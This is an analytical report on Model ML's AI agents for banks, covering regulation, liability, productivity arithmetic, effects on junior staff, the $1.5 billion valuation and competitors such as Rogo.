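Many banks are still working out how to stop an AI system that goes wrong. In the first half of 2026, Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and information, asked 230 US banking professionals where their bank was least prepared for AI risk. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* reported that 34% chose the means to shut a model off and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The headline overstates the result, because a bank may have a procedure, even a weak one, in the area its banker chose.

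In an article on Model ML's funding round, *金融AI新創獲2.5億美元B輪融資 估值衝上15億美元*, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) cited a different survey, in which eight of 70 bankers (11.4%) already restricted AI agents' access to customer accounts and another sixteen (22.9%) planned to within six months. 何 used these figures to show that banks are wary of financial AI, then discussed Model ML's security certificates.

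The figures come from a survey of banks and credit unions in Texas and parts of Louisiana and New Mexico by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, a regional arm of the US central bank. It collected the answers between 27 October and 4 November 2026, according to its *Banking Conditions Survey* page.

The question almost certainly concerned agents belonging to the banks' customers. PYMNTS's *Banks Draw Lines Around Customers’ AI Agents* (2026) presented the survey as being about how much access such agents should have to online bank accounts. The timing also fits, since CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* described banks finding customers' personal agents at work inside their accounts in October. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported the same month that large US banks would not let outside agents move money on their own.

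A customer's agent comes from outside and uses a login the bank did not intend for software, whereas the bank chooses Model ML's agent, sets its permissions and can read its logs. A bank could ban customers' agents and buy Model ML's without inconsistency, so the survey is very weak evidence about demand for tools like Model ML's. The Wolters Kluwer survey is more relevant because it covers AI that banks run themselves.

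### Which rules apply

Most of the relevant rules predate AI agents but cover them because they cover any tool a bank uses. Regulators paid more attention to AI during 2026, as PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Tighten Oversight of Possible AI Risks* (2026) reported in October, so a bank needs to check the current text of each rule before relying on it.

**US model risk.** The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, set out their basic approach to model risk in 2011 in guidance called SR 11-7. It defines a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates. Under the guidance, banks should keep a list of their models, have people who did not build them test them, and monitor the results. The guidance also covers models bought from suppliers, even when the supplier keeps the workings secret.

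An LBO spreadsheet fits that definition fairly well, but an agent that writes slides fits it badly, and SR 11-7 was written in 2011 without generative AI in mind. A bank should find out whether later guidance has replaced SR 11-7 and whether it covers agents. Even if it doesn't, the bank must manage the agents' risks under its general duty to operate safely. According to a September 2026 Dallas Fed article for bankers, supervisors expect innovation to come with governance, controls, testing and accountability.

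An agent is harder to test than a credit score because Model ML's router may send the same request to a different AI model next month, and the supplier may update that model. If a bank tests the agent only once, the combination it tested may no longer be in use. The bank could ask Model ML to keep to a set list of permitted models for important work and to give notice before changing the list.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, requires firms to supervise their staff and their communications under written procedures. In 2024 it reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. US securities law also requires brokers and investment advisers to have written policies against the misuse of inside information, so the barrier problem is legal as well as technical.

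Brokers must also keep business communications, including internal ones, for at least three years under a Securities and Exchange Commission rule. By default, Model ML keeps audio and video for 7 days and meeting transcripts for 42 days. Short retention is good for privacy, but if a transcript counts as a required record, the bank has to copy it to its archive before Model ML deletes it. The bank should also decide whether requests to the agent and the agent's answers and drafts count as required records.

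**United Kingdom.** The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the largest banks, set out its model-risk principles in SS1/23. They took effect in May 2024 for banks that use approved internal models to calculate their capital. Under SS1/23, a model's output can be words or numbers, so an agent that writes company assessments is more likely to be covered than under the 2011 American guidance.

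A second UK policy, SS2/21, covers outsourcing. For important services, the contract should let the bank and its regulator inspect the supplier, state where data may go, and control the use of subcontractors, which for Model ML would include Microsoft and the AI labs. The bank also needs a plan for leaving the supplier. It can keep using its finished spreadsheets and presentations, which are ordinary Office files, but skills, memory and custom agents may be much harder to move to a rival's software.

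The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, investment firms and many asset managers. They must keep a register of their technology contracts, report major technology incidents and test their systems. Contracts that support critical or important functions need stricter terms, including inspection rights and an exit plan. Producing pitch books may not count as a critical or important function, but relying on the agents for lending decisions or trading could. A bank should therefore review the classification as it uses the agents for more tasks.

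DORA mainly concerns whether technology stays secure and available, so an agent that runs without interruption but produces the wrong valuation may not count as an incident under it.

### Who answers for an error in a client document

If an AI agent makes a mistake, the bank is responsible first, because it has the contract with the client and the licence from the regulator, and its name is on the slides. Cognetryx, a technology supplier, wrote in its account of an industry survey that if an agent makes a bad call, "the regulated institution owns it". Individuals may also be held responsible. FINRA can discipline a manager who failed to supervise, and under UK rules a named senior manager is responsible for each major area of a bank.

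The client may still find it hard to recover a loss. Banks usually limit their liability in their engagement letters, and many pitch books carry a warning not to rely on the figures. A client would generally have to show that the bank was careless and that the error caused the loss. Using an AI agent is no defence if a competent banker would have checked the number.

The bank might then claim against Model ML, depending on their contract. Suppose an agent uses $50 million as the pump maker's profit when the right figure was $47 million, and the client overpays by $24 million. If the bank compensates the client in full, and its software contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, or $2 million, the bank bears the other $22 million. Such caps are common in business software contracts. A supplier would also argue that the bank had agreed to review the work.

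The outcome of such a dispute will often depend on records. The bank would need to show which sources the agent used, which version of the slides the client received, and who approved them. A footnote citing the seller's presentation would prove where the $50 million came from, and also that the reviewer could have checked the source and seen that the figure left out the cost of closing a factory.

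## What a bank gains, and what happens to junior staff

Tracing an agent's figures back to their sources takes time, which reduces what a bank gains from the agent. The gain could be fewer hours per document, more work from the same staff, or revenue the bank would otherwise have missed, but one does not automatically lead to the next. If an analyst finishes a pitch book on Thursday instead of Saturday, the bank saves money only if it eventually employs fewer people, and it earns more only if someone uses the spare days to win or serve a client.

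### From an hour to five minutes

The most specific public figure for time saved comes from OpenAI's August 2026 account of Model ML. At one global asset manager, an analyst used to spend about an hour assembling a tearsheet, a one-page summary of a company. It now takes about five minutes. OpenAI does not name the asset manager, give the number of tearsheets behind the estimate, or say whether the five minutes include checking, though the word "assemble" suggests they don't.

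A tearsheet suits an agent unusually well because it is short, has a fixed layout and uses mostly figures already in databases. In its funding announcement, General Atlantic makes the much bigger claim that the agent can analyse breaking news about a company "in minutes rather than days", but it gives no timed example.

In the Composite tests, GPT‑5.6 Sol built an Excel workbook in seven minutes on average, and the older GPT‑5.5 took less than four. Analysts' time costs a bank far more than those minutes of computing, so the saving depends mostly on how long people spend checking and repairing the workbook.

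### How review changes the saving

Suppose a tearsheet takes 60 minutes by hand. The agent drafts one in 5 minutes and an analyst checks it in 15. If the draft fails the check, the analyst discards it and makes the page by hand. With a failure rate of q:

**Expected time = 5 + 15 + 60q = 20 + 60q minutes**

| Drafts that fail | Expected time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 minutes | 67% |
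| 20% | 32 minutes | 47% |
| 50% | 50 minutes | 17% |
| Two thirds | 60 minutes | None |

If more than two thirds of the drafts fail, the analyst would do better to ignore the agent. These numbers are illustrative, and small changes to the assumptions move the break-even point a long way:

| Change to the example | Expected time | Saving vanishes when |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst also spends 10 minutes writing the request | 30 + 60q | 50% of drafts fail |
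| The analyst does other work while the agent runs | 15 + 60q | 75% fail |
| A page made by hand needs the same 15-minute check | 20 + 75q, against 75 by hand | 73% fail |
| A failed draft takes 20 minutes to repair | 20 + 20q | Never |

The time saved depends most on whether analysts can repair bad drafts instead of redoing them. If an analyst can fix a bad draft in less than 40 minutes, the agent saves time even if every draft is bad. The agents can therefore still save time despite the low share of presentations that passed Model ML's readiness gate. If all of the 56.7% of Sol's presentations that failed had needed a complete redo, the saving in this example would be only about 10%, but many of them probably needed only a few slides corrected.

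*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, applied the same formula to 220 tasks from 44 occupations. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task by hand and 109 minutes to review an AI model's version. GPT‑5 produced its drafts 90 times faster than the experts did. But experts preferred its work to a human's only 39% of the time, and the formula assumed that the rest of the drafts had to be fully redone by hand. With review and redoing included, the expected time was about 360 minutes per task, only 1.12 times faster than working by hand.

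That assumption was harsh, because when other experts rated the drafts that had lost, they most often judged them usable but weaker than the human's. Only about 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recalculated the result without assuming how much work a failed draft takes to fix. The gain could be anything from 1.12 times, if every failure means starting again, to 3.56 times, if fixing takes no work.

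GPT‑5 came out in August 2025, and current models fail less often. But better models can't push the gain much past the upper figure, because an expert who spends 109 minutes on review can be at most 3.7 times as fast as one who takes 404 minutes to do the work by hand. A bank can exceed that limit only by shortening the review. Cutting it to 40 minutes would raise the limit to about ten times. The footnotes that open the original document may therefore help Model ML's customers more than the next AI model, as long as people click on them.

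### Errors that get past the reviewer

A study that measures only time can make an analyst who skips checking look more productive than one who checks. Lijo gives a hypothetical example of two analysts who each use AI to write a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, accepts it without checking and finishes in six minutes.

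Lijo's remedy is to report the cost per error at which the tool stops paying for itself. In the tearsheet example, the tool saves 28 minutes a page at a 20% failure rate. If the new process also lets through two more errors per hundred pages than the old one, the bank benefits only if the average error costs less to put right than 1,400 minutes (28 ÷ 0.02), or about 23 hours, of staff time. A wrong figure in an internal list of possible targets would probably cost much less than that, but the $3 million mistake in the pump maker's profit would cost far more.

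People do seem to make this trade without noticing. Lijo reworked results from an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who deliberately gave consultants a task that GPT‑4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got the answer right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT‑4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time. A third group, who had GPT‑4 and an overview of how to prompt it, were the fastest at 26.2 minutes and the least accurate at 60%. Today's models would do much better on that task, but every model has tasks it handles badly, and the user may not know which they are.

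Lijo also tested AI reviewers on short briefs drawn from company filings. When the reviewer was told that 30% of the drafts contained an error, it caught them all. When it was told that the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. The test involved one AI model and no people, so it only suggests how bankers might behave. Still, a bank that tells its staff an agent is 97% accurate should expect them to check less, and should make sure the figure holds for the work they do.

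### More work from the same team

*BankerToolBench* surveyed 129 current and former investment bankers, who said they spent more than half of a typical week carrying out deals and preparing pitches. They rated this the most demanding part of the job. Suppose an analyst works 70 hours a week, 35 of them on such tasks, and agents cut those 35 hours by 40%, after counting the time spent reviewing their output. That would free 14 hours, or a fifth of the week, so four analysts could do the work of five. Agents do not shorten calls, meetings or waiting for clients, so the saving would be smaller the more of the 35 hours these take up.

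The bankers in the survey gave the AI tools they had used, such as Hebbia and PitchBook's, an average of 3.12 out of 5 for usefulness. The main complaints were too many errors (78%), the amount of manual review (66%) and work too unreliable to show clients (66%). The survey results came out in April 2026, so they do not cover the latest tools.

Model ML's evidence on this point is usage data. General Atlantic reported 26 times as many daily active users in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. That is good evidence that people find the software worth opening, though a daily user may have made ten presentations or asked one question. Extra capacity can also go into producing more versions of the same document, since a partner who can get five versions of a pitch book by morning may ask for them.

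Asset managers have published somewhat more about results. McMurray's *AI on the buy side* describes an index by the research firm Evident of 30 asset managers, including hedge funds and private equity firms. They had disclosed 320 uses of AI since 2023, and 178 of those had a measured effect on the business. The private equity firm Carlyle was one of the few to report a total. It claimed $470 million of "value creation" in 2024, after 90% of its staff had begun to use generative AI. That sum also includes gains from other new technology, so it doesn't show how much AI contributed.

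### Do the agents help banks earn money?

Chaz Englander made a stronger claim in November 2026. The agents are "no longer productivity and efficiency tools", he said in Dina's *Model ML raises $250m at a $1.5bn valuation for bankers' AI agents* (2026), because they now help banks earn money. His company has not published a figure for this gain.

The claim is also new. A year earlier, Englander said in FinTech Global's *Model ML secures $75m to expand AI workflow product* (2025) that the company was "eliminating the grunt work". Ajinkya Patwardhan was still selling the software in those terms in early November 2026, when he told Yovchev that its appeal to finance professionals is more hours in the day. Banks talk about AI in much the same way. Place wrote in *Tech leaders say AI could end humanity. Banks still love it* (2026) that they had embraced it to cut costs and become more efficient.

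An agent could plausibly bring in revenue by helping bankers work faster. A banker who reaches a client with a good analysis on the morning of a rival's takeover bid has a better chance of winning the work than one who arrives later that week. A team could also pitch more often. Suppose it makes 100 pitches a year, wins five deals and earns $3 million from each, or $15 million in total. If agents let it make 130 pitches at the same success rate, it would win on average 1.5 more deals a year and earn another $4.5 million.

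The extra pitches will probably do worse than that, since a sensible team already pitches to its best prospects. If only one in a hundred succeeds, the extra 30 bring in an average of $900,000 a year. Competitors will buy agents too, so the pump maker's owners may hear ten pitches instead of five, but they will still hire one bank. Early buyers could take fees from slower rivals, but the industry would earn more only if cheap analysis made smaller deals worth doing.

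The gain also depends on how a firm charges. Investment banks earn most of their advisory fees when a deal closes, so doing the work in fewer hours doesn't reduce those fees. Consultants and accountants who bill by the hour could lose income unless they change how they charge. This is a possible problem for Model ML, whose customers include Deloitte and PwC.

Investing is a more direct test of whether AI can earn money, because returns are easy to measure. According to McMurray, Bridgewater's $4.5 billion fund in which AI makes the investment decisions had gained 16.4% in 2026 by the end of September, while its flagship fund, which people run with help from the firm's AI lab, had gained over 18%. The AI fund has made money for its investors, but nine months is too short to tell skill from luck. Model ML's agents prepare material for people who make the decisions, so their effect on revenue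 is harder to isolate.

A bank could isolate the agents' effect by giving them to some teams several months before others and comparing pitches made, success rates and fees per banker over the same period. Until someone publishes such a comparison, it is more accurate to call the agents efficiency tools that may help a bank earn more.

### What banks have disclosed about use and jobs

About half of banks were piloting AI agents in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026). Because these were trials, the figure is better evidence of interest than of savings.

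Most of the public statements about jobs concern operations staff, who process payments, settle trades and open accounts. Investment banking analysts do different work and are a much smaller group. *AI's impact on operations has been brutally efficient* (Toulon, 2026) is the source for the statements by JPMorgan and Wells Fargo and for the count of lost jobs. *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* (Crosman, 2026) is the source for the hiring freezes.

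| Date | Disclosure | Kind of evidence | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | JPMorgan expects about 10% fewer people over five years | Forecast | Consumer bank operations |
| May 2025 | JPMorgan tells managers to resist adding staff where possible | Policy | Whole bank |
| December 2025 | Wells Fargo's chief executive calls AI "extremely significant" for headcount | Opinion | Whole bank |
| April 2026 | Six large US banks have shed about 15,000 employees | Measured change, cause uncertain | All staff |
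| July 2026 | Banks freeze hiring in some areas as they deploy AI | News report | Operations and some analyst jobs |

JPMorgan's forecast works out to a staff reduction of about 2% a year, which a bank can usually achieve by not replacing everyone who leaves. Marianne Lake, who gave the forecast, thought the actual reduction would be larger. The 15,000 jobs, a figure Toulon took from a New York Times report, are roughly 1.5% of the six banks' combined workforce of about a million.

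Toulon also describes how the work changes for those who stay. The custody bank BNY has "digital employees", AI agents with names and their own access rights, that check payment details before the money moves. BNY's chief data and AI officer, Sarthak Pattanaik, said the human operator's role was now to train them. Payment checks follow fixed rules and come in large numbers, so success at them is weak evidence of how well agents can value companies.

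Agents have reached deal work more slowly. Goldman Sachs launched an assistant in January 2025 to help its analysts and bankers find data, build financial models and draft reports, according to a CNBC report cited in *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025). But in July 2026, *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) found that large US banks were using agents mostly in trading, treasury and wealth management, with advisory work still to come.

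Crosman's headline puts analysts alongside operations staff, but in banks "analyst" can mean someone who studies loan applications or customer data, as well as a recent graduate who builds LBO models, so a freeze on one kind of analyst doesn't imply a freeze on the others.

### Telling AI from the deal cycle

Investment banks hire more analysts when they expect many deals and fewer when they expect a slump. They recruit a year or more ahead, so the size of each analyst class reflects a forecast made at least a year earlier. A smaller class in 2027 could therefore have nothing to do with agents.

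A better measure is the number of deals per analyst. Suppose a team of ten analysts works on 40 deals, or four each. The next year the team has eight analysts. If it worked on 24 deals, or three each, a weak market explains the smaller team. If it worked on 48, or six each, agents are a plausible explanation, though the analysts may also have worked longer hours or on simpler deals.

In the first quarter of 2026 the six banks earned $47 billion, 18% more than a year before, while employing fewer people, so the fall in headcount does not look like the result of a slump. All six gave AI some of the credit. There were other causes too, such as a reorganisation at Citi, which had announced in January 2024 that it would cut about 20,000 jobs. Banks also have mixed motives when they explain job cuts, because investors may like to hear that AI is responsible, but staff and politicians will not.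 Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo said most of his peers were reluctant to talk about it openly.

Measured evidence shows that large banks employ fewer people in total, and there is good reason to think AI is part of the cause in operations. These disclosures include no figures for job losses or changes in hiring among investment banking analysts.

### How junior bankers would learn

Model ML's people argue that agents improve junior jobs. Patwardhan told Yovchev that investors with more time can study an industry more deeply and develop "their own taste and judgement", which he considers more valuable than worrying about a footnote on slide 68. This is a good argument, because moving text boxes at two in the morning teaches an analyst very little about companies, and one who spends less time on it could work on more deals and meet more clients.

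The opposite worry is that banks will hire fewer juniors, and that those they hire will miss the practice that teaches judgment. An analyst who has reconciled fifty sets of accounts by hand will suspect that the pump maker's $50 million profit leaves something out, but one who has only approved finished slides may not. In the tests of whole deals, agents were weakest at choosing inputs, so banks need reviewers with this judgment more than they did before.

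In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, a reviewer keeps looking for errors until another minute of checking is likely to save less than a minute of work. If the reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error, and an error that slips through wastes ten hours, about 0.85% of documents go out with a mistake. If a less experienced reviewer needs ten minutes, the share doubles to 1.7%. A better AI model doesn't reduce that share until its error rate falls below it, because the reviewer responds to better drafts by checking less. Real reviewers are less calculating, but the model shows why a bank that spends less on training may end up with more errors.

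The two sides disagree mainly about which tasks teach judgment. Agents help if analysts learn mostly from discussing assumptions with senior colleagues, because they leave more time for it, but they do harm if analysts learn by making mistakes in a spreadsheet and finding out why. Each side is probably right about different tasks. Analysts can learn where a return comes from by building an LBO model but not by formatting a slide, though both are junior work.

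Banks also have little incentive to solve the problem on their own. Many analysts leave after two or three years, often for private equity firms, so other employers get much of the benefit of their training. Banks have put up with this because analysts do useful work from their first months. If agents do that work for less, a bank might prefer to hire experienced people trained elsewhere, though this won't work if every bank does it.

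One precaution that takes little time is to have juniors make some documents by hand and compare them with the agent's version. In the earlier example, doing this for one tearsheet in ten would add an average of six minutes per page, reducing the saving at a 20% failure rate from 28 minutes to 22. The analyst would get regular practice, and the bank would find out how often its agent is wrong.

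## What the $1.5 billion valuation assumes, and who competes

Banks have published little about what agents earn for them, and Model ML has not published its revenue. Investors still valued the company at $1.5 billion in November 2026. Whether that valuation makes sense depends on Model ML's current sales, how fast they can grow, and whether the company can keep its customers when its rivals include the suppliers of its AI models and office software.

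### How a funding round sets a valuation

A private company has no daily share price, so its valuation is the price investors agree to pay for each new share, multiplied by the total number of shares. Suppose Model ML had 100 million shares before the round (an invented number). If the $1.5 billion includes the new money (a "post-money" valuation), the existing shares were worth $1.25 billion, or $12.50 each. The $250 million then bought 20 million new shares, or 16.7% of the new total of 120 million.

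If the $1.5 billion excludes the new money, it is a "pre-money" valuation. In that case, each share cost $15, the $250 million bought about 16.7 million new shares, and those shares make up 14.3% of a company worth $1.75 billion.

General Atlantic announced "a $1.5 billion valuation" without specifying whether it was pre-money or post-money. Startups usually quote the post-money figure, so 16.7% is the better guess. Both percentages assume that Model ML issued new shares for the whole $250 million, but in some rounds part of the money goes to founders or employees who sell shares they already own.

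The price also depends on the rights that come with the shares. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which often carry a liquidation preference. If somebody buys the company, the common form of this preference lets the investors either get their original money back first or take their percentage of the sale price. The table applies that rule to a 16.7% stake that cost $250 million, ignoring any preferences that investors from earlier rounds may hold.

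| Sale price | Series B investors receive | Everyone else receives | Change for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | $500 million | $2.5 billion | +100% |
| $1.5 billion | $250 million | $1.25 billion | None |
| $750 million | $250 million | $500 million | −60% |
| $400 million | $250 million | $150 million | −88% |

If the company lost half its value, the new investors would lose nothing and the founders and staff would lose 60%. Protected shares are therefore worth more than ordinary ones, so a headline valuation that prices every share as protected overstates the value of the ordinary shares. Some investors get stronger rights, such as twice their money back, and may accept a higher headline price in return. The terms of Model ML's shares are not public, so outsiders can't tell how large the overstatement is.

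### How much revenue would justify the price

The rows below are scenarios, not estimates of Model ML's revenue. The last column uses the price of a similar product from Rogo, a New York company. Sacra's *Rogo* puts that price at about $3,300 per user a year. Sacra is a research firm that estimates private companies' finances.

| Annual recurring revenue now | A year earlier, if it grew 12-fold | Valuation as a multiple of revenue | Users needed at Rogo's price |
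|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million | $1.25 million | 100 | 4,500 |
| $30 million | $2.5 million | 50 | 9,100 |
| $60 million | $5 million | 25 | 18,200 |

Prices that investors paid for other AI companies in 2026 help show which rows are ordinary. Modal, which rents out computing power for AI, raised money in October at a valuation of $15.75 billion, just under 16 times its annualized revenue of just over $1 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn*. Cognition, which makes coding agents, was valued at about 53 times revenue, according to Riley (2026), in *AI coding startup Cognition raises $2B at $48B valuation*. Rogo's April valuation of $2 billion is about 38 times the $53 million of recurring revenue that Sacra estimates it had reached by August.

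To be worth $1.5 billion, Model ML would need revenue of about $95 million at Modal's multiple, $40 million at Rogo's, or $28 million at Cognition's. Modal is the least comparable of the three, because a company that rents out processors usually keeps less of each dollar of revenue than a software company does. Rogo's multiple is understated because it divides an April valuation by August revenue. If Rogo's revenue was $30 million in April, its investors paid about 67 times revenue.

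Model ML's investors may have paid a higher multiple than any of these because its revenue was growing so quickly. But the comparison year began only about five months after the company's public launch, and a twelvefold rise from a small base can add a modest amount. In the middle scenario, Model ML's revenue rose by $27.5 million in a year. Sacra estimates that Rogo's revenue grew only 3.5-fold between the end of 2025 and August 2026, but rose by $38 million in those eight months.

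Investors who pay a high multiple of revenue are forecasting fast growth. Suppose the new investors want to triple their money in five years, which is about 25% a year, and that buyers will then pay ten times revenue for the company. If Model ML sells no more shares in the meantime, it would have to be worth $4.5 billion and have $450 million in revenue. Its revenue would have to grow by 97% a year if it starts from $15 million, 72% from $30 million, or 50% from $60 million.

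All three rates are far below the past year's, but Model ML would have to sustain them for five years. At Rogo's price, reaching $450 million would take about 136,000 users. Sacra estimates that private equity and hedge funds employ roughly 100,000 professionals worldwide, so Model ML could not reach that total by selling only to investment firms. It would also need many users at banks and at clients such as Deloitte and PwC, or a much higher price per person.

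### Why users grew faster than revenue

Daily active users rose 26-fold in the same year that recurring revenue rose 12-fold. If the two figures cover the same dates and customers, recurring revenue per daily user fell by about 54%.

The drop could be good news, because banks often pay for software before most of their staff use it. If 15% of paid users opened Model ML on a typical day in 2025 and 32.5% do now, that increase would explain the entire drop without any cut in price. Customers that expand from one team to a whole division also tend to get a discount. Light users who joined through email or Teams would lower the figure too.

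Less favorable explanations are that many of the new users are on free trials, or that Model ML cut its prices to win business from rivals. Heavier use could also reduce profits. If customers pay a fixed fee per person, Model ML pays for the tokens used by each extra request but earns no extra revenue. If AI models cost it 10% of revenue a year ago and the cost per daily user has stayed the same, they would now cost almost 22%. The company therefore has a strong reason to move work to its own cheaper models.

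Knowing how much last year's customers are paying this year would help to separate these explanations. If a group that paid $2 million in 2025 now pays $5 million, greater use is turning into revenue. If it pays $1.8 million, sales to new customers are masking lower spending by existing ones. Model ML's November announcement gave growth rates only for the company as a whole, which can't distinguish the two cases.

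### Investors who are also customers, advisers or suppliers

FT Partners has the most complicated position. It says it was Model ML's financial adviser on the Series A and that one of its affiliates led the round. An adviser to a company selling shares normally pushes for a high price, while an investor wants a low one. FT Partners and Model ML also agreed to develop software together over several years.

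Unlike most investors, FT Partners knows the product from daily use. Its decision to invest again in the Series B is better evidence than its first investment, because this time a new outside investor helped set the price.

HSBC's investment came from its venture programme, not from the people who use the software. Stanciuc described the programme as part of an $81 billion alternative investments business, and found its head, Patrick Sixsmith, more measured about the deal than Chaz Englander was. Sixsmith's team could presumably ask colleagues whether the agents work. Its stake shows that professional investors liked the company, but not how many of HSBC's bankers rely on the software.

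A customer that owns shares in Model ML can gain as much on paper from its own purchases as it pays for them. Suppose a bank owns 2% of the company and signs a contract worth $2 million a year. If investors value Model ML at 50 times revenue, the contract adds $100 million to the valuation and $2 million to the bank's stake, which in effect offsets the first year's cost. There is no sign that HSBC or FT Partners buys for this reason, but an investor would want to know what share of recurring revenue comes from shareholders.

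Microsoft, by contrast, has more to gain from support for its own products than from investment returns. Its fund, M12, had $275 million invested in early 2024, and Fortune (2024) pointed out that returns on that sum could hardly matter to a company with $212 billion in yearly revenue. Model ML pays for Azure and gives banks another reason to keep Microsoft 365, so Microsoft could benefit even if its shares in Model ML do badly. M12 also typically backs 18 to 20 young companies a year, according to Microsoft. Its investment may bring Model ML closer to the engineers who build Excel and PowerPoint, but Microsoft could still compete with it.

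General Atlantic's investment supports the valuation more strongly than any other investor's. QED, the other lead investor, already owned shares from the Series A, which a higher price made more valuable. General Atlantic had no earlier stake to protect, and it presumably saw revenue figures that aren't public.

Banks in this market often invest in their software suppliers. Wells Fargo backed Rogo's January round. Citi, Barclays, BNP Paribas, MUFG and Société Générale later added about $30 million in total, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *华尔街最火的“金融AI”创始人*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. That averages $6 million each. Banks of this size could make investments of that size in several competitors at once, which lets them follow the technology closely without committing to one supplier.

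### Rogo, the closest rival

Former junior bankers started Rogo in 2021. Its agent, Felix, can update an Excel model that spans dozens of worksheets, trace a strange result to the assumption that caused it, and draft the documents for a company sale. A senior banker can email marked-up slides and get a corrected version in 20 minutes instead of two days, according to Rogo's chief executive, Gabe Stengel. The junior banker on the deal sees a record of every change.

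All of this closely resembles Model ML's product. Model ML calls itself the only AI workflow builder made specifically for financial services, but Rogo's existence makes that claim hard to defend.

| | Model ML | Rogo |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | "Hundreds" of institutions (August 2026) | More than 300 institutions (August 2026) |
| Users | Not public; daily users up 26-fold in a year | More than 40,000 |
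| Annual recurring revenue | Not public; up 12-fold in a year | About $53 million (Sacra's estimate, August 2026) |
| Price | Not public | About $3,300 per user a year (Sacra's estimate) |
| Total raised | More than $350 million | More than $300 million by April 2026 |
| Latest known valuation | $1.5 billion (November 2026) | $2 billion (April 2026) |

The customer count comes from Wallstreetcn's *3个月估值翻2倍！这家AI金融独角兽，要抢华尔街分析师“饭碗”了* and the funding total from Financial IT's *Rogo Raises $160M Series D to Scale the Agentic Platform for Finance* (2026). The valuation is Bloomberg's figure, as summarised in Ben's Bites' *Rogo, which uses AI to help lighten junior bankers' workloads*. Rogo was valued at $350 million in April 2025 and $750 million in January 2026, and its valuation nearly tripled in the three months after that. An April valuation is old in a market that moves this fast, so little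 can be concluded from the two headline figures about which company is worth more today.

At $3,300 a year each, Rogo's 40,000 users would bring in $132 million, two and a half times Sacra's estimate of its annual revenue. Large customers may get discounts, many users may be on trial, or Sacra's estimates may be wrong. Model ML's number of users, if it ever becomes public, may therefore be a poor guide to its revenue.

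Model ML and Rogo share at least one customer: Moelis, an American investment bank, is on Model ML's client list and among the Rogo users that Sacra names. Different teams may have chosen different products, or Moelis may be comparing them. Either way, a company's presence on a client list doesn't mean it has settled on one supplier. Rogo's other customers include JPMorgan, Bank of America, Lazard and Rothschild, while Model ML has expanded further into accounting and consulting.

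Hebbia, another American company, is best known for software that answers the same questions about many documents at once and arranges the results in a grid. Model ML's Grid tool does much the same. Investors valued Hebbia at about $700 million in July 2024, but that figure is too old to compare with the other two companies' valuations. Hebbia's revenue has risen since, according to The Information's *Rogo, Hebbia Revenue Rises as Claude Finance Threat Looms*.

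### Charging by the person

Rogo charges per user, as Bloomberg does for its terminals. This makes budgeting easy for banks, but Rogo could lose revenue if its software makes analysts as productive as it hopes. If four analysts can do the work of five and a bank shrinks its team to match, Rogo loses a fifth of its revenue from that team.

Stengel would like to charge for results instead, for example a fee for each finished information memorandum, the document that describes a company to possible buyers. At $3,300 a year for each banker, a bank pays $330 per memorandum if the banker produces ten a year, and less if the agent also does other work. A bank that earns millions from a sale might well pay more. It would also expect a refund when the document is wrong, so Model ML would take on some of the cost of errors that banks now bear.

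How much suppliers of agents can raise prices depends on what else the bank buys. Sacra reports that FactSet charges more than $30,000 per user a year, about nine times Rogo's price. Suppliers of agents could see that as proof that banks will pay well for a tool they need. But FactSet already has the contract and the data, so it could include an agent at little extra cost.

### Data companies and banks that build their own

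FactSet's Pitch Creator builds pitch books inside Microsoft Office, and FactSet claims it cuts the manual work by 80%. S&P has added an AI assistant and a document reader to Capital IQ Pro, and Bloomberg summarises earnings calls in its terminal. Model ML's agents draw on FactSet and Capital IQ, so Model ML depends on two companies that sell competing tools.

Smaller companies compete on single tasks. Mosaic, which automates building deal models, charges by use and partners with the investment bank Evercore. A bank that mainly wants faster LBO models might find Mosaic enough.

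The largest banks can also build their own software, and Sacra names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Citi as banks that do. Building makes more financial sense for them than for small firms. At Rogo's price, a bank with 20,000 bankers would pay $66 million a year, enough for a large team of engineers. A firm with 200 bankers would pay $660,000, which might cover two or three engineers.

Even so, JPMorgan uses Rogo, and Citi has invested in it. Banks seem to build the parts they consider sensitive and buy the rest. The customers who could bring Model ML the most revenue therefore also have the best alternatives, and can use them to bargain.

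### Will the AI labs take over this business?

Anthropic and OpenAI supply Model ML and also sell directly to its customers. Anthropic has offered a version of Claude for financial firms since July 2025, with links to data suppliers such as FactSet and PitchBook, and has since put Claude inside Excel. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to companies and has an Excel version too. The Information said startups in this field face "nagging doubts" about whether the two labs will destroy them.

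The case for the labs starts with how capable their models are. Stengel told an interviewer that by the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the models could do nearly anything a junior banker does if given the right instructions and background. If most of a product's improvement comes from its supplier, the supplier can offer the same improvement to everyone. Kleiner Perkins, Rogo's lead investor, argues the opposite in *Rogo* (2026), saying that generic AI tools "fall apart" when finance demands precision and a clear audit trail.

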